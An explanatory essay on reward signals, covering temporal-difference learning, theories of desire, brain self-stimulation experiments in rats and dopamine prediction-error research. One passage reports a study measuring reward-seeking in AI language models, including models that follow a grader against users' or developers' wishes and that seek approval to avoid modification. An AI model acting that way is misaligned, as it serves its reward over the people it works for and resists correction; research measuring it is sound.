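# Whether humans and animals want their own reward signals

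## What is a reward signal, and what would it mean to want one?

In reinforcement learning, a learner adjusts its behaviour according to a reward signal, which is a number, or its equivalent in a brain, that scores how well things went. The reward source is the event that normally triggers this signal, such as eating food or finishing a task. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes reinforcement learning as the form of machine learning closest to what humans and other animals do, and many of the field's algorithms began as ideas about animals.

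A learner of this kind might come to want either the source or the signal. The two usually occur together, so behaviour rarely shows which one the learner wants. They separate in wireheading, when someone triggers their own reward signal directly, without the source it normally tracks.

### A rat, a lever and a pellet

A hungry rat is in a chamber where a lever slides out of the wall from time to time. If the rat presses the lever, a feeder clicks and drops a food pellet. At first the rat hits the lever by accident while sniffing about. After some days it presses as soon as the lever appears.

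In the textbook description of such a learner, the policy is the learned rule that turns situations into actions, here something like "lever out, press it". The reward signal, r, is one number at each moment, zero most of the time and positive when the rat eats. The value function is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The lever sliding out of the wall brings no reward itself, but its value becomes high once food reliably follows. Sutton and Barto stress that learners choose by value more than by immediate reward, since a good action often leads to reward only later.

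By the time the delayed pellet arrives, the rat has turned left, scratched, sniffed a corner and pressed the lever, and any of these could become more likely next time. Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier actions, thoughts or cues the reward strengthens. Values help with this because, once the click predicts the pellet, the click can strengthen the press straight away, before any food appears.

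Temporal-difference learning is the best-known method for acquiring such values. It compares each prediction with the one that follows a moment later, and computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. One version, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), also counts changes in what the learner expects later. V(now) is the estimated value of the situation the learner is leaving, V(next) is the estimate for the one it is entering, and r is the reward it collects on the way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ is positive if things go better than V(now) predicted and negative if they go worse. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, changing V(now) to V(now) + αδ.

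Suppose, for example, that the rat already presses reliably and only has to learn its predictions. The pellet gives r = 1, γ is 1, α is one half, and all values start at zero. On the first trial, δ is zero at the lever and the click, and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the pellet. Half of that error is added to the value of the click, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the click therefore produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the error at the pellet falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Half of the error at the click is added to the value of the lever, which rises to 0.25, so by the third trial the lever alone predicts some reward.

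| Trial | δ when the lever slides out | δ when the feeder clicks | δ when the pellet arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The error has moved from the food to the lever, the earliest cue that predicts it. It moves no earlier because the lever appears at unpredictable times. Waiting mostly leads to more waiting, so the value of waiting stays near zero (the calculation treats it as exactly zero), and each appearance of the lever is better than expected. If the experimenter empties the feeder on trial eleven, the usual moment of eating passes with r = 0 and δ drops to about −1. Many neuroscientists think bursts of dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release, carry a quantity like δ.

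People disagree about how literally to apply all this to brains. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* attributes much of the disagreement to definitions. Brains do reinforcement learning if the term covers any process in which good results make the preceding behaviour more likely, but not if it means the particular algorithms in current AI papers.

### Food, r, δ and pleasure

People use the word "reward" for the pellet in the chamber, for r, for δ and for the pleasure of eating. The primary reward r is the learner's own scoring of what happens to it. Sutton and Barto explicitly liken r to a signal inside the brain rather than an object or event, and a memory, an idea or a hallucination could also set it off. Evolution supplied the scoring rules, such as that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* locates these rules mainly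 in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain. Sutton and Barto doubt that any single "master" signal in an animal's brain corresponds to r. They treat r as an abstraction over many systems that each assess some aspect of how things are going.

The prediction error δ directs changes in values and policy, and Sutton and Barto call it a reinforcement signal to distinguish it from r. By trial ten, r at the pellet is still 1, but δ is nearly 0. A rat that wanted r would be content with the same dependable pellet for life, while a rat that wanted δ would find a fully expected meal worthless and go looking for surprises. The phrase "reward signal" covers both scoring outcomes and driving changes in values and policy, which different quantities can do, so anyone who says that an animal wants its reward signal has to say which neural activity they mean.

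Pleasure also differs from a reward signal. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo identified pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, but evidence collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) makes this hard to accept. Some drugs cause pleasure without involving that system, and rats that have lost it still seem to enjoy tastes. Reward signals also occur without conscious feeling. *Pleasure and Desire* gives the example of signals about sugar and fat that travel from the gut to regions below the cortex (though the essay counts these as unconscious pleasure). The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson also distinguish "liking", or pleasure, from "wanting", the pull of a cue or object, which they call incentive salience. Wanting and pleasure can occur separately.

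### What "wanting" could mean

Philosophers disagree about what wanting is, and their theories have different implications for the rat. On the most widely held view, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. A rat could then want its reward signal only if it had something like beliefs about how to get it. On pleasure-based views, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory, which holds that an organism desires something if it uses its representation of that thing to drive reward-based learning. On this theory, a rat whose brain treats pellets as rewards desires pellets, and the reward signal is part of the mechanism of that desire rather than its object.

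Theories in this last family differ over which part of the reward system matters. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If desiring something means that the reward system would treat it as a reward on receipt, Marge seems to have desired frog legs even while the thought of them disgusted her. Pober instead ties desire to what the system predicts will be rewarding, which fits better with what moves people to act.

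No experiment on rats will decide between these theories. It is more useful to divide "it wants its reward signal" into claims that observation can bear on. In rising order of strength, they are:

1. The signal reinforces whatever precedes it.
2. The learner works for the signal as an outcome that it represents.
3. The learner prefers the signal without the source to the source without the signal.
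4. The learner wants the signal under that description, as "my reward".

Claim 1 is the easiest to test. Researchers can leave the feeder empty, connect the lever to something that sets off the signal, and count the presses. They call it self-stimulation when an animal or person triggers electrical or light stimulation of their own brain in this way. If pressing increases, claim 1 is true of that stimulation.

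It is also a weak claim, because a signal that strengthened nothing would hardly count as a reward signal. A signal can strengthen a response without creating a desire. Pober cites Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he meets, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people hesitate to say that he wants the radios on, and a rat that presses a lever only because past signals stamped in the habit would be much like him. The AI researcher Alex Turner bases an argument on this difference between what reward does to a learner and what the learner wants.

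### The devaluation test

According to claim 2, the rat presses because it foresees the signal and wants it. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. The animal acts because it represents the outcome and wants it, so it stops when the outcome loses its value. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, goal-directed action requires the animal to combine knowledge of what the action causes with the current value of the result.

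The standard way to detect it is the devaluation test. In an early version from 1981, which Sutton and Barto describe, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such sessions, the injected rats refused the pellets. A day later, Adams and Dickinson returned the lever, but it no longer released anything. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. They seem to have combined two pieces of knowledge, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. This is the common reading, though not every psychologist accepts it.

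A second experiment by Adams, published in 1982, gave the opposite result with longer training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less once the pellets made them sick. Rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as before. Their pressing had become a habit, an action that a situation triggers without any thought of the outcome.

Reinforcement learning theorists describe the same contrast as model-free and model-based. A model-free learner acts from stored habits or values, while a model-based one uses a model of the world to predict outcomes. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a maze in which a left turn at the start leads to boxes worth 0 and 4, and a right turn to boxes worth 2 and 3. A trained rat goes to the 4. If the rat is then placed directly in that box and finds that the reward has fallen to 1, a model-based rat will turn right at its next start and collect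 the 3, since it can work out the consequences. A model-free rat has to walk the old route again, perhaps many times, before its stored values change enough. Real animals appear to use both methods. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues, with some justification, that researchers use the two terms loosely and have no coherent theory of how the systems interact, but the behavioural test does not depend on these terms.

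Training conditions matter as much as the amount of training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that rats trained to press a lever during 30-second tones were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can produce a habit in simpler set-ups. Those rats could earn food in only half of the tones, and a habit did form when food was available in every tone. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. If so, a lever that always delivers brain stimulation is likely to produce a habit, and thousands of presses on it would be poor evidence for claim 2.

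Testing claim 2 requires devaluing the signal itself. The experimenter would train an animal to press a lever for stimulation, make the stimulation unpleasant or unwanted while the lever is absent, and then bring back the lever but have it do nothing. An immediate drop in pressing would show that the animal had been working for the stimulation as an outcome. Satiety can be used instead of sickness to devalue an outcome. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice fill up on the flavour of drink they had worked for, and compared their pressing with a day on which the mice had filled up on another flavour. Another test, contingency degradation, delivers the outcome whether or not the animal acts. Animals that have learned what their action causes then perform it less, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains.

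Devaluing food cannot show whether a rat wants pellets or the reward signal they produce. Lithium presumably changes both the rat's attitude to pellets and the reward signal from them, so the rat would stop pressing in either case.

### Signal without source, and signal as such

Testing claim 3 requires giving an animal a choice between two levers. One triggers the signal without delivering food, and the other delivers food while the experimenter blocks the signal it would normally cause. The blocking is necessary because an ordinary food pellet also causes a signal, so an animal that prefers brain stimulation to the pellet may just be choosing the stronger signal.

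The result also depends on when the choice is made. When the pellet's signal is blocked, the pellet gives r = 0, so temporal-difference learning lowers its estimated value with each trial. Almost any reinforcement learner would therefore choose the signal late in the experiment, whatever it preferred on the first day. Early choices are more informative, and the best evidence would come from a learner that could understand both options before trying either, which people can do from a description but rats cannot.

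Claim 4 requires the learner to understand even more. Someone may crave the warmth that follows a drug without knowing that neurons are signalling a reward. They want an event that happens to be their reward signal, without wanting it as their reward signal. To test whether a learner wants the signal as a reward signal, researchers can change only what it believes about where reward comes from and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

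Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, apply a test of this form to AI language models. The reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs. They train two copies of one model on documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then measure how differently the copies behave. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about what the grader rewards influence its behavior, and they look for cases where it follows the grader against the wishes of users or developers. Earning high reward does not by itself make a model reward-seeking, because a model can do that without representing reward at all.

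The method does not show whether the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which wants approval as an end, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Their measure counts both. The same ambiguity arises with a person who takes a stimulant to finish a piece of work. To find out whether that person also wants the signal as an end, one would have to take away the work and see whether they still took the drug.

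## Will animals work to have their own brains stimulated?

In late 1953 James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, found by accident that a rat would come back for an electric current in its own brain. Olds knew a lot about learning but little about brains, so a graduate student, Peter Milner, was teaching him to implant electrodes. They were aiming for the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that after Olds's first attempt at the surgery, an X-ray of the skull showed the electrode far forward of its target. The rat died before anyone could examine its brain.

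Olds put the rat in a large box and gave it a brief current whenever it entered corner A. By his own account, quoted at length in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the rat kept returning to that corner. At first Olds took this for curiosity. The next day he gave it a pulse for each step towards corner B, and the rat reached it within five minutes. He could steer the rat almost anywhere in the box. Then he kept food from it for 24 hours and placed it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right arm, he gave it a pulse of current. The rat learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food.

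### Fifteen rats and a lever

Milner built a box with a lever so that he and Olds could count how often a rat pressed it to send current through an electrode in its brain. The first rat learned within about five minutes and then pressed roughly once every five seconds. After half an hour Olds switched off the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports on 15 rats with electrodes in nine places. The researchers set each rat's voltage just high enough to have a noticeable effect, between 0.5 and 5 volts. Each day's test had three hours with the current on and half an hour with it off, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. The score was the percentage of 30-second intervals in which the rat responded at least once. The table below uses figures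 from SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
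| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The current clearly reinforced pressing in the septal area, near the front of the brain just above the hypothalamus (claim 1). The contrast between sites makes this convincing, because a current that merely excited the rats should have raised pressing everywhere. Rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, so they were probably avoiding it. However, most sites were tested in one or two animals. The percentages also don't measure how fast the rats pressed, since two well-spaced presses a minute would have scored 100%.

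In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats with a rewarding electrode pressed a pedal at least 200 times an hour. A rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening it could look out of, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rates reached 7,000 an hour with electrodes in the tegmentum and often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, but only 400 to 1,100 in the anterior hypothalamus. Of 76 electrodes in an early survey of the midbrain and forebrain, 36 supported self-stimulation and 11 produced avoidance. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review, cites similar results in cats and monkeys and at some electrodes in a dolphin.

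### Was it more than a compulsion?

Some of Olds's colleagues thought the current might agitate a large animal in a small box, where almost any movement would hit the pedal. Others suggested that each pulse left something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. Olds answered both objections with a maze. One group of hungry rats ran it for food and another for stimulation at the goal. The stimulated rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. Before each of those later runs, they had received no current since the previous day, so an itch could hardly explain their speed.

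Olds had rats cross an electrified grid to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains, and raised the shock to their feet until they stopped crossing. Well-fed rats running for stimulation endured stronger shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating. Olds judged that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as that hunger.

These results make claim 2, that the rat works for the stimulation as an outcome it represents, more plausible, but they do not establish it. Temporal-difference learning would also make a model-free rat run faster each day, and might make it cross a painful grid. A devaluation test, with the current off, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

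Olds tested rats hungry one day and full the next, giving them eight minutes at each of a series of rising currents. Many pressed more for brain stimulation when hungry, but only at certain currents. One rat pressed three times as much when hungry at 10 microamperes, but hunger made no difference at any other level. In another rat, the difference appeared only from 25 to 35 microamperes. Within the hypothalamus, the large effects came from electrodes towards the back, and Olds found none in the part of the anterior hypothalamus he explored. At other sites, sex hormones affected how readily rats pressed. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate pressed for 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but would not press even for 55 when its testosterone was low. Olds concluded that the reward system has separate divisions for food, sex and other needs.

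However, the hunger differences that Olds reported all appeared while the pedal was delivering current. A rat may have pressed less when full because each pulse then had less effect on it. A learner that relied only on stored values would discover this after a few presses, without having to foresee it.

The hunger results suggest that some electrodes imitated the signals that food normally produces in the brain. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate when the experimenters stimulated its lateral hypothalamus also stimulated itself there at a high rate. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) found neurons in monkeys that responded to food only when the animal was hungry. The monkeys stimulated themselves in the same region, and did so less when they were full. At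 such sites, the current may activate the neurons that the sight or taste of food normally activates.

Olds's electrodes were imprecise, exciting cells out to at least half a millimetre from the tip. Thompson reports that in 1971 Olds and two colleagues tried much finer electrodes and found places where the current produced only eating, only drinking or only self-stimulation. The larger electrodes had probably been activating several systems at once.

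### Did the rats starve?

The rats of 1954 could not have starved themselves by pressing the lever, because they spent only a few hours a day in the lever box and ate normally outside it. In the popular version of this research, however, the rat presses until it starves. A French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon, for instance, describes a rat with an electrode in its septal area that stimulates itself without pause and no longer takes the time to eat.

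How long a rat keeps pressing depends on where the electrode is. Olds reported in 1958 that a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when the current was available for one hour a day. When it was available for 24 hours, the rat pressed about 1,000 times in the whole period. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept going. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

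Rats did come close to starving in later experiments, when their feeding time was limited. Olds describes one such experiment in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later article for general readers. The rats could get food for 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When the experimenter added a pedal for brain stimulation during those 45 minutes, they almost entirely stopped eating, and Olds thought they would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in. He was probably referring to work by his student Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy. *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior* (Panksepp, 1967) cites their 1965 paper and another by Spies from the same year as evidence that rats would stimulate themselves through their daily feeding session and in effect starve. The effect depended on where the electrode was.

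The finding is real, but the feeding schedule explains much of it. The rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day, so one that spent most of that time pressing had no other chance to eat until the next day. A rat could starve by repeatedly choosing the next pulse over the next mouthful while the weight loss built up over days, without preferring stimulation to staying alive. Hunger often increases self-stimulation in the lateral hypothalamus, so missing one meal may also have made a rat press more at the next.

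Under other conditions, rats choose food over stimulation. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave five rats, kept at about 90% of their normal weight, a choice between two levers. One delivered half a second of stimulation to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the lateral hypothalamus, and the other delivered one or two sugar pellets. The stimulation ranged from barely rewarding to a frequency that produced nearly the maximum rate of pressing. The rats preferred sugar in some comparisons and showed no reliable preference in the others. Their preference for sugar tended to grow during the session rather than fade as they ate.

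The study used only five rats, and its design limited the stimulation. Each choice delivered one short burst followed by a five-second wait, whereas Olds's rats could press several thousand times an hour. The rats might well have chosen a longer burst over a pellet. Still, the result shows that rats don't always choose rewarding stimulation over food. Their choice depends on how strong the current is, how much food is on offer and how long they have to get both.

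None of these choices tests claim 3, the preference for signal without source, because the experimenters did not block the signal that the food causes. The experiments are even further from testing claim 4, because a rat could behave the same way in them without any idea of reward signals.

### Fast quitting and free pulses

Some peculiarities of self-stimulation made early researchers doubt that it was ordinary reward. Rats that press a lever for stimulation usually quit soon after the current is turned off, while rats trained with food keep pressing for longer after the food stops. After a break, rats trained with stimulation often don't start again until the experimenter gives them a free pulse, which researchers call priming. If something keeps them from the lever for a few minutes, they can lose interest even without making an unrewarded press.

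The psychologist J. A. Deutsch proposed that each pulse both rewards the last press and creates the motivation for the next. If that motivation fades with time, his proposal would explain all of these oddities. The rat would also be a poor example of claim 2, since it would want stimulation mainly when it had just had some. The maze results offer some support for this. Panksepp notes that Olds's stimulated rats began each day more slowly than they had finished the day before, though they improved from one morning to the next. Rats running for food did not slow down overnight.

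Panksepp then tried to produce the same oddities with food. He fitted rats with tubes that sent liquid food directly into their mouths when they pressed a lever. They learned quickly, quit quickly and responded to priming, and they lost interest when he blocked the lever for the first two minutes after the food stopped. The match was best in rats that could eat freely between sessions and so worked more for the taste than out of hunger. This is good evidence that the oddities arise largely because the reward arrives at once and meets no pressing need. Herberg had already traced part of the fast quitting to training, because rats give up sooner after long, unvarying runs of stimulation.

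Stimulation can also affect behaviour long after any priming should have worn off. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds describes an experiment by Carol Kornblith in which rats received brief stimulation in the part of an enclosure they liked least. That part often became their favourite, and two seconds of current could change their behaviour for as long as seven days. Rats will also work through long gaps between rewards. In a 1965 experiment that Panksepp cites, they pressed one lever 200 times to make a second lever appear, and each press of the second lever brought stimulation.

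The lack of satiety is harder to explain away. McMurray and colleagues gave another 13 rats choices between stronger and weaker stimulation, and the rats kept choosing the stronger one at a steady pace for the whole session. When the same rats chose between larger and smaller numbers of pellets, both their pace and their preference for the larger number fell over time. Stimulation doesn't fill the stomach as food does, so Panksepp tested whether adding fullness would make rats stop. He put tubes into the stomachs of four self-stimulating rats and pumped in a little fluid after every fifth press. Two of them began to take long breaks as water or milk accumulated, though a free pulse brought them back to the lever. The other two kept pressing. One was still pressing after taking in 59 millilitres of sugar solution, which had raised its weight by 21%, and Panksepp found it dead the next morning.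 Fullness therefore reduces the appeal of stimulation at some brain sites, but at others rats keep pressing even after taking in far too much food.

### How much is a pulse worth?

The rate of pressing is a poor measure of how much a rat values stimulation, because a rat can only press so fast, and drugs or the current itself may affect its movements as well as its motivation. Peter Shizgal's group at Concordia University in Montreal instead measures how much time a rat will give up. To earn one burst of pulses, the rat has to hold a lever down for a total time that the experimenters set, and it cannot groom, explore or rest while holding it.

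In a simplified form of the group's model, the share of time the rat spends working is

T = Rᵃ / (Rᵃ + (P/P₀)ᵃ)

Here R is the intensity of the reward as a fraction of its maximum, P is the price, and P₀ is the price at which the rat spends half its time working for the strongest stimulation. The exponent a describes how sharply the rat responds to price. If a is 2, doubling the price from P₀ at full intensity lowers T from 50% to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Halving the intensity at price P₀ lowers T to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), which is also 20%.

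The intensity of the reward rises with the frequency of the pulses and then levels off. When experimenters plot the time an animal spends working against both pulse frequency and the work required for each reward, they get a surface shaped like the corner of a plateau, which they call the reward mountain. A drug that makes the system more sensitive to pulses moves the mountain along the frequency axis. A drug that amplifies the reward, or makes the work seem easier, moves it along the required-work axis. Older methods varied only frequency or only effort and could not distinguish these effects.

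Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, used the method to test the standard account of self-stimulation. Drugs that boost dopamine reduce the current a rat needs, while drugs that weaken it increase that current and, at high doses, stop the pressing. Yet dopamine fibres are so thin that the usual currents excite few of them directly. For nearly forty years, the accepted explanation was that the electrode excites thicker fibres of the medial forebrain bundle, which excite dopamine neurons, which then produce the reward.

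Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues had rats work for light that activated their dopamine neurons directly, and gave them a drug that slows the removal of released dopamine. The drug shifted the mountain along both the axis for stimulation strength and the axis for required work. In earlier experiments with electrical stimulation, the same drug had shifted it almost entirely along the axis for required work. In the model, this means that dopamine from the light-driven neurons acts before the point where reward intensity levels off, while in electrical stimulation dopamine acts only after that point. A single chain through the dopamine neurons cannot easily produce both results, so the researchers propose that dopamine neurons and the fibres that the electrode excites form parallel routes that join further on.

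The argument relies on a model of how rats trade effort against reward, and it compares rats from separate studies. Still, it weakens a common view that a rat pressing the lever is giving itself bursts of dopamine. The electrical experiments establish claim 1 for the current, but they don't show what role the current plays in the rat's learning. It could act as the primary reward r, the prediction error δ, or some mixture that no natural event produces.

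## Is dopamine the brain's reward signal?

Dopamine comes from a small number of neurons in the midbrain, most of them in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, which helps to select actions and includes the nucleus accumbens. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give several reasons for linking these neurons with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it. Electrodes along dopamine pathways are among the best for self-stimulation, and animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. These findings don't show what the neurons do when an animal gets something good in the ordinary way, so Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys.

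### Juice, a light and a missing drop

Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or received a drop of fruit juice, and the bursts were much the same for both. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce them.

In one task, the monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired at the light but no longer at the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing fell below its background rate just when the juice would normally have arrived. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons fired at the juice again.

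These neurons responded to the difference between what the monkey got and what it expected. If they had simply registered juice, they would have kept firing at every drop. Psychologists already had reasons to think that animals learn from such differences. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin discovered an effect called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the sound adds no information. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) explains that blocking ruled out the idea that animals associate any two events that occur close together. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation in which each trial changes what an animal has learned in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what all the cues together predicted. Temporal-difference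 learning later extended the idea from whole trials to successive moments.

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) connected this mathematics with the monkey recordings. Montague later told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected the work seven times. In the better-known 1997 paper, Schultz, Dayan and Montague simulated a learner that received two cues and then a reward. Over repeated trials, the error δ moved from the reward to the first cue, and when they left out the reward on one trial, δ became strongly negative. The dopamine neurons had shown the same pattern, as does δ in the earlier example of the rat and the feeder.

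To predict when juice will come, the simulated learner needs some record of how long ago the light appeared. Schultz and colleagues assumed it had a separate trace for every moment after the light, each with its own adjustable prediction, and admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this. Much of the later argument has been about this assumption.

They also pointed out that δ is a single number, so it doesn't indicate what kind of reward arrived. An animal that learned from δ alone might approach food when thirsty. Other parts of the brain must therefore represent what the reward is.

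### Can a burst of dopamine cause learning?

The recordings showed that dopamine bursts accompany surprising rewards, but not that the bursts cause learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they do, using Kamin's blocking effect. The researchers first taught rats that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port in the wall. After about two weeks, they added a flashing light to the sound and gave the same sugar water for four more days. Because the sound already predicted the sugar water, the rats should have learned little about the light, as the researchers had confirmed in other rats.

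The rats in the main group had a genetic modification that allowed laser light, delivered through a fibre in the brain, to activate their dopamine neurons. During the four days with both cues, the researchers switched on the laser for one second each time sugar water arrived. This added a burst of dopamine that a fully expected reward would not normally cause. One control group lacked the modification, so the laser light caused no burst. A second control group had the modification but received its bursts between trials.

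The next day, the researchers presented the flashing light alone, with no sugar and no laser. On the first trial, the main group spent more time at the port than either control group. The extra burst had made them learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. The effect was brief, and the difference was not statistically reliable when averaged over all three test trials. In further experiments, the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing and activated the dopamine neurons at the usual time of the reward. The rats kept visiting the port more than the controls did, and some of the difference lasted into the next day, when the laser was off.

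The researchers also tested whether the stimulation worked by making the sugar water seem better. They let rats drink grape and tropical punch flavours on different days, and activated dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. The rats might instead have learned to expect the stimulation itself, as a second reward alongside the sugar. Steinberg and colleagues think this is unlikely because it requires the rat to keep two independent sets of predictions, whereas cues normally compete to predict a reward, but they did not test this directly. The rats would also poke their noses into a hole to receive the stimulation, which establishes claim 1 for dopamine bursts, that they reinforce whatever precedes them.

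### A circuit that could compute the error

If dopamine neurons carry δ, something has to subtract one prediction from the next. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) identified a circuit in mice that could do this. They come from the Harvard laboratory of Naoshige Uchida, a leading defender of the prediction-error account. Natural rewards activate many parts of the brain, so after the mice smelled an odour, the researchers used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead of giving the mice water.

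With training, D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, named after the dopamine receptor they carry, became more active in response to odours that predicted stimulation. The dopamine neurons gradually developed the pattern of δ. The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons in untrained mice, and the dopamine neurons responded with a quick burst and then a delayed drop.

This sequence in effect subtracts the recent past from the present. Suppose that D1 activity represents V, the reward the animal expects, and that an odour makes V jump from 0 to 1 and stay there. The dopamine neurons first receive the new activity's positive effect and fire a burst. Then the delayed negative effect cancels the positive one, and firing returns to normal. If V later falls back to 0 and no reward arrives, only the negative effect remains for a moment, and firing dips. Untrained mice show this response, so the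 subtraction seems to be built into the wiring rather than learned.

In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) collected reactions from other researchers. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham noted that the experiment measured changes in the mice's facial expressions, and would be stronger if it showed that stimulating the circuit changed their choices. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton called the study "really beautiful", but said it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value, which is r in the equation. The circuit shows only how the brain might compute δ once it has r and V.

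### Dopamine as a signal of causes

Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the prediction-error account is wrong. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), they propose that when something important happens, an animal learns by searching its memory for what has preceded such events more often than chance would explain. In their account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause. Food is such an event from the beginning, and a cue becomes one after the animal learns that it leads to food.

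Looking forwards and looking backwards can give different answers. Suppose that a tone sounds 10 times and food follows every time, but that another 30 pieces of food arrive unannounced. Looking forwards, the tone predicts food with a probability of 100%. Looking backwards, only 10 of the 40 pieces came after a tone, or 25%. An animal can convert one probability into the other with Bayes' rule, if it also knows how common tones and food are:

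P(food | tone) = P(tone | food) × P(food) / P(tone)

Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that their model reproduces blocking and other classic results, so those results can't be used to choose between the theories. They devised eleven tests for which the theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table covers six of these tests, with two combined in the third row.

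| What the researchers did | What the standard prediction-error model predicts | What happened, as the causal model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gave untrained mice drops of sugar water at random times, on average 12 seconds apart | The response to a drop starts high and falls slightly | The response rose with experience |
| Compared drops that came after short and long waits | A larger response after a short wait | A larger response after a long wait |
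| Lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | A weaker response to the sound, and a dip after 3 seconds | No significant change, and no dip |
| Stopped giving sugar after the sound | The response to the sound disappears as the mice stop licking | The response outlasted the licking |
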